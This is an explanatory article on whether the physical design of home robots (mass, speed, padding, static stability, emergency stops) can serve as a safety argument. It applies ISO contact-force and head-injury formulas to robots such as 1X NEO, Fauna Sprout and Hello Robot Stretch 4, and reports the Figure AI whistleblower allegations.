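# Form factor as a safety argument for home robots

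## What the argument says and which home robots rely on it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. It moves wheels, arms or grippers, so unlike a chatbot it can break a glass or bump into a child. Households have used simple versions for two decades, mainly robot vacuums and later robot mowers. Companies now want to sell machines that fold laundry, fetch drinks and clear toys off the floor. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoids (robots with a head, arms and usually two legs) at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. It still describes household humanoids as prototypes.

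Home robots are hard to make reliable. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. If nobody can eliminate these mistakes, the next best thing is a robot whose mistakes do little damage, and several makers of home robots say they have built one. They point to its form factor, which is its physical make-up, including its size, mass, shape, materials, joints, strength, reach and sensors. On this view, a light, soft or slow robot is safe because of its physical make-up, whatever its software does.

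Payload is the weight a robot can hold or carry. It changes with posture, because a load has more leverage on the joints when the arm is extended. Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4*, the specification page for a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm, lists 4 kg with the arm retracted and 2.5 kg with it extended. Reach is how far from its body a robot can use its gripper. Stretch 4 has a reach of 55 cm, plus 6 cm of wrist. Isaac 1, a laundry-folding robot from the San Francisco company Weave Robotics, can reach about 97 cm outwards and 203 cm up, enough for most kitchen shelves, according to Yanko Design's *Weave’s $8,000 Isaac 1 Is the Home Robot That Dresses Like Furniture*.

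The software in such machines increasingly includes a vision-language-action model (VLA), an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction ("put the cup in the sink") into robot movements. Developers train a VLA on examples instead of writing its rules, so nobody can tell from its code what it will do with an unfamiliar cup. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026), a paper on a child-sized humanoid, distinguishes two ways of connecting a learned model to a body. In one, a single model drives the joints or the gripper directly. In the other, the model sends commands to separate low-level controllers, which engineers can test separately. These controllers are also a convenient place to set a limit.

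### The argument in three premises

"It's small, so it's safe" is too loose to test. The claim becomes testable when it concerns one harm at a time:

1. The harm requires a certain physical ability, such as a given force, speed, height, reach or kind of sensor.
2. The robot's body lacks that ability.
3. Nothing the software does, and nothing anyone commands, can supply it.

If all three premises are true, the robot cannot cause that harm, whatever makes the software attempt it. The cause could be a programming error, a badly trained model, a misheard instruction or a stranger with the owner's password. The argument's main attraction is that it holds in all these cases, so an assessor can reach the conclusion without understanding the AI model at all. This is useful when the model is a neural network that its developers only partly understand.

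A robot vacuum cannot scald someone by pulling a pan of boiling water off the hob. That would require reaching worktop height and gripping the handle, and the vacuum is about 10 cm tall and has no arm, which no update can change. The argument therefore holds for scalding this way. It fails for an elderly man tripping over the vacuum in a dark hallway, because that harm requires only an object on the floor in the wrong place. The vacuum can be that object, so the second premise is false. The argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each harm, and any harm that the robot's body doesn't rule out has to be dealt with in some other way.

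Each premise can go wrong in a different way. The usual mistake with the first is to consider only one way a robot could cause a harm. A robot too weak to hurt anyone with its hand may still be strong enough to carry a knife or a kettle. The second premise has to cover the most the hardware can do, but brochures usually describe what it does in normal work. On its *NEO* page, for example, 1X rates the tendon drives that move the humanoid's joints for a nominal load and, for fewer cycles, a peak load three times as high, and an argument from weakness has to use the peak.

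The third premise is the strictest because it fails for any limit that a settings menu, a software update or a remote operator can lift.

### Body limits, enforced software limits and trained behaviour

Suppose a household robot's gripper closes on a child's finger. There are three quite different reasons why the finger might come out unhurt.

A home robot's gripper may have a motor too weak to crush a finger. If the jaws close on one, they stall, and a command for more force has no effect because the motor is already at its maximum. This is a body limit, meaning a limit set by the hardware, and getting around it requires installing a bigger motor.

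Alternatively, the motor may be strong enough to hurt someone, but code outside the learned model caps the force. If the model outputs a command for full power, the code passes on only a fraction of it. This is an enforced software limit, and it works as long as the code runs, the sensors it depends on read correctly, and nobody with access raises the cap.

With trained behaviour, the motor is strong enough to hurt a finger and no code caps its force, but the model has learned not to squeeze fingers. The child's safety then depends on the model recognising a finger in poor light or half inside a sleeve, and on its behaving in the child's kitchen as it did in training. The advantage is that the robot can still crack a walnut, which it couldn't do if its gripper were too weak to hurt a finger or had a simple force cap. A model that can tell walnuts from fingers may use the gripper's strength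 only on the walnuts.

Only the body limit satisfies the third premise as stated. An enforced software limit satisfies a narrower version, in which nothing *the learned model* does can supply the missing force. The software limit therefore protects a good deal against the model's mistakes, but much less against an intruder or a careless update.

Real robots combine all three kinds of limit, and their makers do not always distinguish between them. *Fauna Sprout* describes three layers of safety that correspond fairly closely to these kinds. The bottom layer is mechanical and electrical: low mass, soft panels, and few places to trap a finger. The middle layer is a safety subsystem that runs on its own embedded processors, separate from the main computer, and keeps enforcing limits even when an application crashes. The top layer consists of learned control policies and vision systems. The robot's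 code limits the force at its fingertips to 12 newtons, about the weight of a 1.2 kg bag of flour. Such a cap is useful only if the motor can exceed it, so despite its small, soft body, Sprout relies on an enforced software limit to protect the child's finger from its grip.

Sprout's yielding movements are a less obvious case because they depend on both hardware and training. Its arm gives way when pushed, partly because the motors are backdrivable, meaning that an outside force can turn them. The team also trained the control policies in simulation, rewarding them for staying stable while resisting outside forces as little as possible. Beneath the trained policies, limits on motor current and power still apply.

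Relying on a robot's physical limits for safety is awkward because those limits can change when its parts are swapped. Stretch 4's wrist has a quick-release mechanism for switching between a compliant gripper, a parallel-jaw gripper and a tablet holder, so the robot may be able to do things with one gripper that it cannot do with another.

### Why engineers start with the design

The preference for body limits is much older than AI. ISO 12100 (2010), the international standard on risk assessment and risk reduction for machinery, sets a fixed order for safety measures. Designers start with inherently safe design, removing hazards from the machine itself by rounding off sharp edges, choosing a driving force too low to injure, or reducing the mass and speed of moving parts. They then address the remaining hazards with guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a light beam that stops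 the machine when someone walks through it. Finally, they pass any remaining risk on to the user through warnings, labels and instructions.

The order is based on experience with how protections fail. Guards break, and workers remove them when they slow the job down. People often do not read manuals. But a blunt edge stays blunt whoever touches it, even a visitor who has never heard of the machine.

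The first step, design, matters even more in homes, where it has to provide most of the safety because guards and warnings are so weak. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit works in factories, concedes in its essay *The Realistic Pathway to Home* that its robots still have accidents and fall over. It calls this acceptable inside a work cell, where barriers separate robots from staff. A kitchen has no such barriers, and a fence around a laundry robot would keep it from the laundry. A warning label is no use to a toddler, a dog or a person with dementia.

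However, ISO 12100 does not match the three kinds of limit exactly. Its provisions on inherently safe design also cover control systems, so a well-engineered force cap can count as inherently safe design without being a body limit. A company may therefore call a software protection "safe by design" in good faith. Trained behaviour has no obvious place in the standard's order, because the drafters wrote for machines whose responses a designer specifies in advance.

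### Musk's 2021 remark

Elon Musk gave the best-known statement of the argument as applied to a humanoid. At a Tesla event in August 2021, he announced a robot, later named Optimus, that did not yet exist. He said Tesla was building it so that, at a mechanical and physical level, "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it". His slide listed a height of 173 cm, a mass of 57 kg, a top speed of about 8 km/h, a carrying capacity of 20 kg and a deadlift of 68 kg.

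The figures only partly support Musk's claim of a body limit. A fit adult can outrun a robot that moves at 8 km/h, but a small child or someone with a walking frame cannot, and they are among the people a home robot would be around every day. Most adults may also not be able to overpower a machine that lifts 68 kg off the floor. Speed is a doubtful body limit for a robot with legs, because how fast it can go without falling depends heavily on its balance software, which improves over time.

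Tesla's 2021 specifications were design targets, and the company revised them as the engineering required. The prototype it showed in September 2022 weighed 73 kg, 16 kg over the target. In December 2023 Tesla presented a second generation it described as 10 kg lighter and 30% faster on its feet, and two years later it released a video of Optimus jogging through a laboratory. Optimus still had no price in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers* (2026). Other makers have not adopted Musk's test. 1X lists a maximum running speed of 6.2 metres per second (22 km/h) for NEO, which few owners could outrun.

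### The robots and their makers' claims

Four recent machines, not all of them in homes yet, show the range of bodies that companies now propose for home robots. The robot vacuum is included for comparison.

NEO has the most orders and the least certain delivery date. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the company opened orders on 28 October 2025 and took 10,000 in five days. In the same announcement, dated 30 April 2026, 1X said that some customers would receive a robot that year and others later, and that the robots it was then producing were going first to its own staff for testing. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November.

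Sprout has been shipping to researchers, educators and commercial developers since January 2026, according to the launch statement from Fauna Robotics (2026). Amazon bought the company that March (Sacra, *Fauna Robotics*). Stretch 4, also a developers' platform, went on sale in May for $29,950, and Hello Robot said in *Introducing Stretch 4!* that the first units would ship in June. At least one is already in use in a home. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a New Hampshire couple whose Stretch 4, on loan from a university project, reminds a man with dementia several times a day to eat, drink and exercise. Weave planned to start delivering Isaac 1 robots in September, in California only.

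| Robot | Mass | Height | Moves on | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | 30 kg | 168 cm | Two legs | On preorder, "upcoming" in November | 1X; Koetsier |
| Fauna Sprout | 22.7 kg | 107 cm | Two legs | Shipping to developers and researchers | Fauna Robotics |
| Hello Robot Stretch 4 | 46 kg | 160 cm | Wheels | On sale to developers and researchers | Hello Robot |
| Weave Isaac 1 | Not given | About 90 cm folded, 175 cm extended | Wheels | First deliveries planned for September, California only | Yanko Design; The Next Web |
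| Robot vacuum (typical) | 3 to 5 kg | About 10 cm | Wheels | On general sale | General product figures |

Hello Robot makes the argument most openly, and its robot, Stretch 4, is the heaviest with a stated mass. "You can't cheat physics when it comes to robot safety," chief executive Aaron Edsinger says in the company's launch release. He argues that a full-size humanoid becomes potentially dangerous when its systems fail, while Stretch 4 is "intrinsically much safer when things don't go as expected". His argument depends on where the mass sits. Wessling (2026), in *Hello Robot’s latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger*, explains that the company keeps the weight close to the floor, so that the robot is less likely to tip, and avoids motors that have to work against gravity to hold the arm up.

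Yet Stretch 4 also shows how designers relax a robot's physical limits to suit its job. Its arm, lift and base move twice as fast as those of Stretch 3, and it is taller and heavier. Charlie Kemp, the chief technology officer, told Wessling that many people with severe mobility impairments sit in powered wheelchairs with their heads higher off the ground, and a shorter robot could not work around them properly. Edsinger acknowledged that safety becomes a bigger consideration as a robot gets "bigger, stronger, and faster", and said of the new model, "we wouldn't say it's safety-certified or anything like that". The company has also added software protections, including joints that react to unexpected contact and speed limits that vary with the robot's pose.

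1X makes a similar claim for a very different body. The company told Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, that NEO's core platform is "safe by design". 1X cites a padded body of lattice polymer "for safety and cushioning", covered joints that make the surface "entirely pinch proof", low-energy tendon drives and a crash-test score for head impacts. All of these concern what happens when the robot touches someone, not what it might pick up or who is directing it when a 1X employee or the owner takes over by remote control.

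Fauna Robotics criticises its competitors most strongly, stating that "most existing humanoid platforms are unsafe around people" because they tend to be heavy, rigid and overpowered. Its own list of safety features includes low weight, a soft exterior and "software-level limits on motor torques", without distinguishing between physical and software protections. Weave hardly argues from safety in the coverage of its launch. The Next Web presents the wheels and claws of its robot, Isaac 1, as a way to save money, and Yanko Design presents the fabric shell as a way to blend in with the furniture. The only hardware restraint either of them mentions is a privacy feature that lets an owner physically disable the cameras.

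Agility Robotics rejects judging a robot's safety by its maker's description. In its essay, Agility defines safety as "the statistical calculation of risk of human injury, validated by 3rd parties" and argues that a private company's opinion is not enough until common standards exist for humanoids at home. Agility sells to warehouses and has an interest in the home market opening late. It is still fair to hold the other companies to its definition, because low body weight is an input to that calculation and their launch material does not give the resulting risk. Agility also points out that a light, padded robot can still be dangerous if it misjudges whether to move something heavy or hot.

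## How mass, speed and softness limit injury from contact

Agility's definition of safety calls for a calculated risk of injury, and engineers can do part of that calculation for contact between a robot and a person. The risk depends on how the contact happens. In a free blow, a moving part hits someone who can recoil, as when a robot turns from the sink and its hand catches a man on the forehead. In clamping, the person cannot move away because a wall, a worktop or another part of the robot is behind them. A free blow lasts a few hundredths of a second, but clamping lasts as long as the motors keep pushing. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) cites a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, in which most robot injuries involved clamping.

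The features that makers advertise do not protect equally against impact and clamping. Light links (the rigid segments of an arm) reduce the mass behind a blow and the first jolt of clamping, but the squeeze that follows depends on the strength of the motors. Padding makes an impact last longer and spreads the force over more skin, until the padding is flat. Covers over the joints keep fingers out of the hinges, but they do not soften a blow or stop the robot's hand from pinning someone to a wall. A folding elbow can also still squeeze a child's arm between the robot's forearm and upper arm.

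Motors that yield when pushed help limit injury. A geared motor adds its own inertia, multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, to the arm's, so an arm with little gearing feels lighter in a collision. A trapped person can also push such an arm away, unless the software is making the motor push back.

NEO combines all these features. heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* described an earlier version with a mostly aluminium skeleton, plastic cages around many of its parts, a partly padded suit, and limbs that gave way when they hit something. It weighed less than half as much as Figure AI's 70 kg humanoid, Figure 02.

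### The contact model

The usual method for estimating collision force comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Its contact limits were added unchanged to ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, in 2025, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Both documents are about factories, but their force limits are the most detailed available for judging a home robot.

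The model treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The first mass is the robot's effective mass, the share of its moving mass that a person feels at the point of impact. The second is the effective mass of the body part. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the body's tissue.

Zanella and colleagues derive the force in a few steps. The robot arrives at speed v while the person stands still. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Conservation of momentum fixes the shared speed at v·m_robot/(m_robot + m_human). The moving masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the difference, ½μv², is in the spring. Here μ, the reduced mass, combines the two masses:

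μ = 1/(1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the formula:

F = v·√(μk)

Whether the robot then bounces off or stays in contact makes no difference to this peak.

ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force for each part of the body. The table gives four of these limits, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last two columns use the formula to give the speed at which a robot with an effective mass of 2 kg would reach each limit.

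| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed at limit, free to recoil | Speed at limit, held still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.20 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.29 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.64 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.75 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

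These limits apply to lasting contact. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification doubles most of them, which raises the limit for the hand to 280 N. It does not double the limits for the skull and face, where it calls for designers to prevent contact whenever they reasonably can.

Pinning a hand to a table halves the impact speed it can tolerate, because a free hand is light and moves out of the way. Pinning the chest changes that speed very little, because a chest is already heavy compared with the robot's arm.

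The limits mark the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. A robot that stays within the limits should therefore not hurt a healthy adult, and even exceeding them may cause pain without injury.

### Why speed matters more than mass

Suppose a robot's hand with an effective mass of 2 kg hits the forehead of someone who is free to recoil. The head's effective mass is 4.4 kg, so the reduced mass μ is 1.375 kg. With a skull stiffness of 150 N/mm, each metre per second of speed adds about 454 N. At 0.25 m/s the force is about 114 N, which is within the limit of 130 N. The 2006 version of ISO 10218 offered that speed as one of its limits for robots working alongside people.

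1X lists a hand speed of 8 m/s for NEO, or about 29 km/h. At that speed, the formula gives about 3,600 N, 28 times the limit. This figure is only a rough indication, because it is based on the forehead compressing by 24 mm like a spring, which would damage a real forehead.

Halving the robot's effective mass from 2 kg to 1 kg reduces the force by about 23%, while halving its speed reduces it by 50%. Mass has the weaker effect because the formula combines it with the mass of the head and then takes the square root. Even an infinitely heavy robot would hit a free head only 1.8 times as hard as the 2 kg hand at the same speed. A hand moving at 8 m/s would need an effective mass below 2 grams to stay within 130 N.

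No useful hand is that light, so a robot this fast must slow down near people. If its motors can reach 8 m/s, it has to rely on an enforced software limit or trained behaviour to do so. A maker could instead build the speed limit into the body with slower motors or higher gearing, but the robot would then be slow at everything, and higher gearing would make its arm feel heavier in a collision.

The load a robot carries also affects how hard it hits. ISO/TS 15066 estimates effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 4 kg of moving parts and an empty hand has an effective mass of 2 kg. 1X does not list an effective mass for NEO, but it gives an arm payload of 18 lb, about 8.2 kg. If the 4 kg arm carried that load, its effective mass would be 10.2 kg and it would hit the forehead with about 170 N at 0.25 m/s, which exceeds the limit. With an empty hand,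 the same arm stays within the limit at that speed.

### What padding changes

In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a force sensor. They used a commercial robot skin made of soft, slightly pressurised pads that can detect contact and stop the robot. To isolate the effect of softness, they ran some tests with the pads' stop signal switched off.

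In free impacts, the padding alone reduced the peak force on one arm, the UR10e, by about 40%. When the sensor could not move away, the padding reduced the peak by only 6% on average. Letting the skin trigger an emergency stop reduced it by 56%, but that protection comes from sensing and control rather than softness. Softness can even interfere with sensing. Svarny and colleagues note that padding delays collision detection by the robot's own sensors.

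They also extended the contact formula by adding the energy that a pad can absorb before it is flat. The pad has its own stiffness, k_s, and can compress by a distance d:

½μv² = F²/2k + ½k_s·d²

The pad has a stiffness of about 3 N/mm at its hardest point and can compress by 16 mm, so it can absorb at most 0.38 joules. In the forehead example, the hand delivers 0.04 joules at 0.25 m/s, all of which the pad can absorb. By this formula, the force reaches 130 N at about 0.80 m/s with the pad, compared with 0.29 m/s without it, which is a large gain for a robot that moves slowly.

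At 8 m/s the hand delivers 44 joules. The pad absorbs less than 1% of that and reduces the 3,600 N force by about 16 N. A pad of the same stiffness would have to compress by about 17 cm to absorb all 44 joules. NEO's lattice polymer may perform better than this pad, but 1X doesn't list its thickness or stiffness.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's result depends on whether the person can recoil. If the forehead in the example is against a wall, the head behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and the force at 0.25 m/s rises from 114 N to 137 N, which is over the limit. Zanella and colleagues point out that the speed limits in ISO/TS 15066 do not account for this case, and they recommend treating the body part as immovable wherever clamping is possible. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) compares readings of the specification with a free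 and with a constrained body. Two competent assessors can therefore reach different conclusions about the same robot.

ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure (force divided by contact area) as well as force, so a narrow fingertip can exceed the pressure limit with a force that would be harmless from a flat palm. According to *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), the specification permits no sharp contact, which rules out a robot holding a knife. The table has no separate entry for the eye, and the 65 N limit for the face does not show how much force an eye can withstand.

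A robot's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues show that the specification's simple estimate is too cautious in some postures and not cautious enough in others. Svarny and colleagues worked backwards from their measurements of some slow collisions with the UR10e and found an apparent mass of 60 kg, where the calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suggest that the arm's dynamics and controller, which the two-mass model ignores, also affect the force. Yet some of their collisions stayed within the force limits at up to four times the permitted speed. Because the errors go in both directions, they insist on measuring each installation in place.

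The 100 people in the Mainz study were also all healthy adults, none of them frail, so a force that was painless for them could still hurt a baby or a grandmother with thin skin.

Zanella and colleagues also warn against assuming that robots designed to work near people are inherently safe. They say the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 moved away from the idea of a "collaborative robot" for this reason. Under the new standard, only an application can be collaborative, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place. By that reasoning, a light arm stirring soup and the same arm reaching over a cot need separate assessments.

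### Crash tests with robot arms

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) measures something different from contact force. Car-safety engineers compute it from the acceleration of a crash dummy's head:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) · ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, t is time in seconds, and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. The score is the highest value for any interval up to a maximum length, which is 15 milliseconds in the version called HIC15. Because of the exponent of 2.5, doubling the acceleration over the same time multiplies the score by about 5.7.

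A new-car crash test report for NHTSA (2025), the US road safety agency, gives a HIC15 threshold of 700. The two dummies scored 246 and 200.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) brought this method to robotics in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*. They took a robot arm to the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC and tested only blunt frontal impacts. The arm weighed 14 kg and had an effective mass of about 4 kg in the posture they chose. They fitted it with a 1 kg impactor and drove the arm into a standard dummy at speeds between 0.2 and 2 m/s. In their 2009 paper, they report that every injury score for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band on the European car-safety scale.

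The contact formula predicts that a 4 kg effective mass moving at 2 m/s hits a forehead with about 1,100 N, more than eight times the pain limit. The low scores therefore show that pain begins far below the level of severe injury. Haddadin and colleagues considered the limits in the 2006 version of ISO 10218 unnecessarily restrictive. That view is reasonable in a factory, where a worker may accept an occasional bruise, but it is harder to apply to a toddler, who has not accepted that risk.

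The group then tested much heavier industrial robots. They concluded that a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 m/s does not threaten a head that is free to move, as measured by the usual head-injury scores. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues found that two industrial robots of very different sizes, the KUKA KR6 and KR500, produced similar scores at the same speed. The contact model predicts this, because once the robot is much heavier than the head, extra mass hardly changes μ.

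This is good evidence about free blows, and it weakens the case for light robots, since heavy ones had similar scores. But it only covers speeds up to 2 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the slowness of robots, since those with geared motors rarely reach the roughly 10 m/s at which car crash tests usually start. NEO's listed hand speed of 8 m/s is close to that, and is four times the fastest speed in the tests with the 14 kg arm. In the contact model, quadrupling the speed quadruples the force and multiplies the HIC by 32.

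Stopping a fast arm after it touches someone does little to reduce the first force peak. Haddadin and colleagues measured peaks lasting 6 to 10 milliseconds when the arm hit the dummy's head. In an earlier paper, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) reported that even perfectly fast collision detection would not lower the injury scores in very rigid head impacts with an arm of similar inertia. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) likewise describes robots that stop on sensing contact as too slow to reduce the first peak much. More flexible joints also made little difference with the 14 kg arm, whose joints already had some give. Protection against a free blow therefore has to come from low speed, low mass or padding, which are in place before contact.

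### Why clamping is different

Mass matters much more when the head cannot move. Haddadin and colleagues identify clamping during a fast movement as a major source of serious injury, especially with massive robots. *Safe Robots* (2007), a research summary from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), attributes this danger to the robots' braking distance. A heavy arm keeps moving after the stop command and may clamp someone against a wall.

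Haddadin and colleagues found that even their light, 14 kg arm could become seriously dangerous to a clamped person when it was close to a singularity, a posture such as a nearly straight arm. An elbow motor with a torque of 10 newton-metres pushes with 100 N when the elbow is 10 cm off the line from shoulder to hand, but with about 1,000 N when it is 1 cm off. People use the same effect when they lock their elbows to push a car. According to DLR, the light arm can press on a clamped head hard enough to fracture bone. Motors that yield when pushed help little in this posture, because pushing back along a straight arm barely turns the joints.

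A robot's payload gives a lower bound on how hard it can squeeze. To hold 8.2 kg, NEO's arm must push up with about 80 N, which is more than the 65 N limit for the face. Its peak force is probably much higher, given the peak rating of its tendon drives. Stretch 4 needs only about 25 N to hold its payload with its arm extended. Its arm may be able to push harder than that, but a robot with a light payload might stay within the limits through weak motors alone.

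Experiments by Svarny and colleagues show how much a stronger arm depends on its safety software. One robot they tested, the KUKA LBR iiwa, weighs 22.3 kg and is designed to work near people. With its collision stop switched off and no skin, its clamping impacts exceeded the sensor's 500 N range even at low speeds. Sprout's software caps fingertip force at 12 N, well below the 140 N hand limit, but that figure does not describe the force of a swinging arm.

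### NEO's crash-test score

1X lists "HIC <250" among NEO's safety specifications. That is well below the car-test threshold of 700, though close to one dummy's score in the 2025 car crash. The specification page does not describe the test behind the figure, so it is unclear which part of the robot struck the head, how fast that part was moving, what the robot was carrying, which dummy was used, or what time window the calculation covered.

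Speed makes the most difference. If the blow is a smooth pulse with the force and duration that the contact model predicts, a 2 kg hand scores roughly 260 at 8 m/s and about 8 at 2 m/s. A score below 250 would be an achievement if 1X tested NEO at full hand speed, but almost any robot would pass at normal working speed.

By this estimate, a HIC of 250 corresponds to a force of about 3,600 N, far above the pain limit, so keeping the HIC below 250 does not rule out painful impacts. Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, note that criteria based on head acceleration leave out bruises and cuts, which are more likely injuries from a household robot. A wiki entry, doc.surf's *Head injury criterion*, mentions a study in which most athletes suffered concussion at a HIC of 250. This evidence is second-hand,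 but it is a reason not to treat 250 as harmless.

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) covers only a sudden jolt to the head. Clamping can crush a head with almost no acceleration, so the HIC may be close to zero. A finger in the eye also hardly moves the head. HIC counts only acceleration in a straight line, not the rotation that a glancing blow to the side of the head can cause. NHTSA developed a separate brain-injury criterion for rotation.

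Children need separate tests because the same blow accelerates a lighter head more. The US airbag standard sets lower HIC15 limits for small-child dummies, at 570 for a three-year-old and 390 for a one-year-old. A toddler's head is also about as high as a kitchen worktop, where a humanoid often uses its hands. 1X does not say whether its figure applies to a child. HIC can also apply to the impact of a falling robot, but this would need another test because a fall puts far more mass in motion than a swinging hand.

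### The allegations against Figure AI

Makers test impacts, but the results seldom become public. Some alleged results emerged in a lawsuit against Figure AI, which wants to put its humanoids in homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

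Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), a blog post based on the complaint, says impact tests on the Figure 02 measured forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports the allegation that these forces were more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult skull. The complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that struck a stainless-steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Kalil writes that the blow left a gash about 6 mm deep in the refrigerator. Gruendel also alleges that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

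If the pain threshold in the complaint is the 130 N limit for the skull, 20 times that is 2,600 N, which the contact formula gives for a 2 kg hand moving at 5.7 m/s. The coverage omits the speed, effective mass and padding in Figure's tests, and whether the target could recoil, so it is not possible to tell from these numbers whether Figure 02 is more dangerous than NEO. NEO's hand would reach a similar force at its listed top speed if its effective mass is 2 kg.

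A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called the allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. No ruling, settlement or trial date appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the status of the case is uncertain and the test results remain allegations.

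## Falling and stopping on legs or wheels

When a robot topples, its whole mass comes down, whereas a swinging hand moves only part of that mass. Fortune (2026) describes humanoids that trip and fall as a physical danger to people with limited mobility, who have more use than most people for a robot that fetches and carries. The chance of a robot falling on them depends less on its weight than on what keeps it upright.

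### Static stability and active balance

A robot is statically stable if it stays upright without power or active balancing. Its centre of mass must lie above its base of support, the area enclosed by the points where it touches the floor, and its body must keep its shape when the motors lose power. A robot with a rigid mast on three or four well-spaced wheels meets both conditions. If something tilts it slightly, its own weight pulls it back, and it falls only if its centre of mass passes the edge of the base. If the centre of mass is 40 cm above the floor and 20 cm in from the edge, the robot tips over at about 27 degrees. Raising the centre of mass to 80 cm reduces that angle to about 14 degrees. Hello Robot keeps Stretch 4's weight close to the floor, which makes it harder to tip over.

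A walking humanoid meets neither condition. During a stride, its centre of mass moves outside its standing foot, and the other foot has to land in time to stop a fall. Even standing still on both feet, it usually needs motor torque to keep its knees and hips from folding. It therefore relies on active balance, in which sensors measure its lean, software calculates a correction and motors apply it, many times a second. A fault in any of these, or a flat battery, can make the robot fall quickly. A rigid body of NEO's height that starts five degrees off vertical takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor.

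Static stability is a limit set by the robot's body, but it prevents only falls caused by losing power or balance control. Bad software can still drive a wheeled robot off the top stair, and a toddler can pull one over. Stretch 4 also has a tilt-avoidance feature, according to Fox News' *CyberGuy: This robo-helper can do chores, shoot hoops*. Wheels do not guarantee static stability, since a robot with two wheels on a single axle has to balance as a walking one does.

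### What happens when someone presses stop

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine whatever its main software is doing. Henry Evans, who is paralysed and cannot speak, has tested assistive robots at home with his caregivers for about 15 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026), he says their first concerns are where the emergency stop is and how to activate it, and that it "gets used surprisingly often". When stopped this way, a wheeled robot freezes in place, while a walking one, in his words, "collapses on anything under it, including the patient".

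Evans has been a key partner in developing the Stretch robots, so he is not a neutral judge of humanoids. But his ties to Stretch do not change the mechanics, and few people have lived with experimental robots for so long. He also questions what legs would add for someone who cannot walk and whose home already suits a wheelchair. This answers the usual argument for legs only in homes like his, because a wheeled robot still cannot follow its owner up an ordinary staircase.

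Freezing can also be harmful if the robot has pinned someone's arm against a bed rail. But people nearby can plan for a machine that stays put, and a caregiver can press the stop button without first checking whether anyone is underneath.

The simplest emergency stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Makers of walking robots can instead use a category 1 stop, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* defines as keeping the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cutting power. Agility's Digit keeps the power on until it can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

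Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company added an external safety controller to Digit. This created a new hazard, because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

A category 1 stop makes a deliberate shutdown much safer, but it needs working motors, a charged battery and some functioning balance control. Sometimes the balance control itself is faulty. In a 2025 test in China, a full-size Unitree H1 humanoid moved so erratically that it knocked over the computer controlling it, and only a complete power shutdown stopped it. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, attributes the movements to badly tuned rebalancing algorithms. When a walking robot is in that state, people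 nearby must either let it keep thrashing or cut its power and let it fall.
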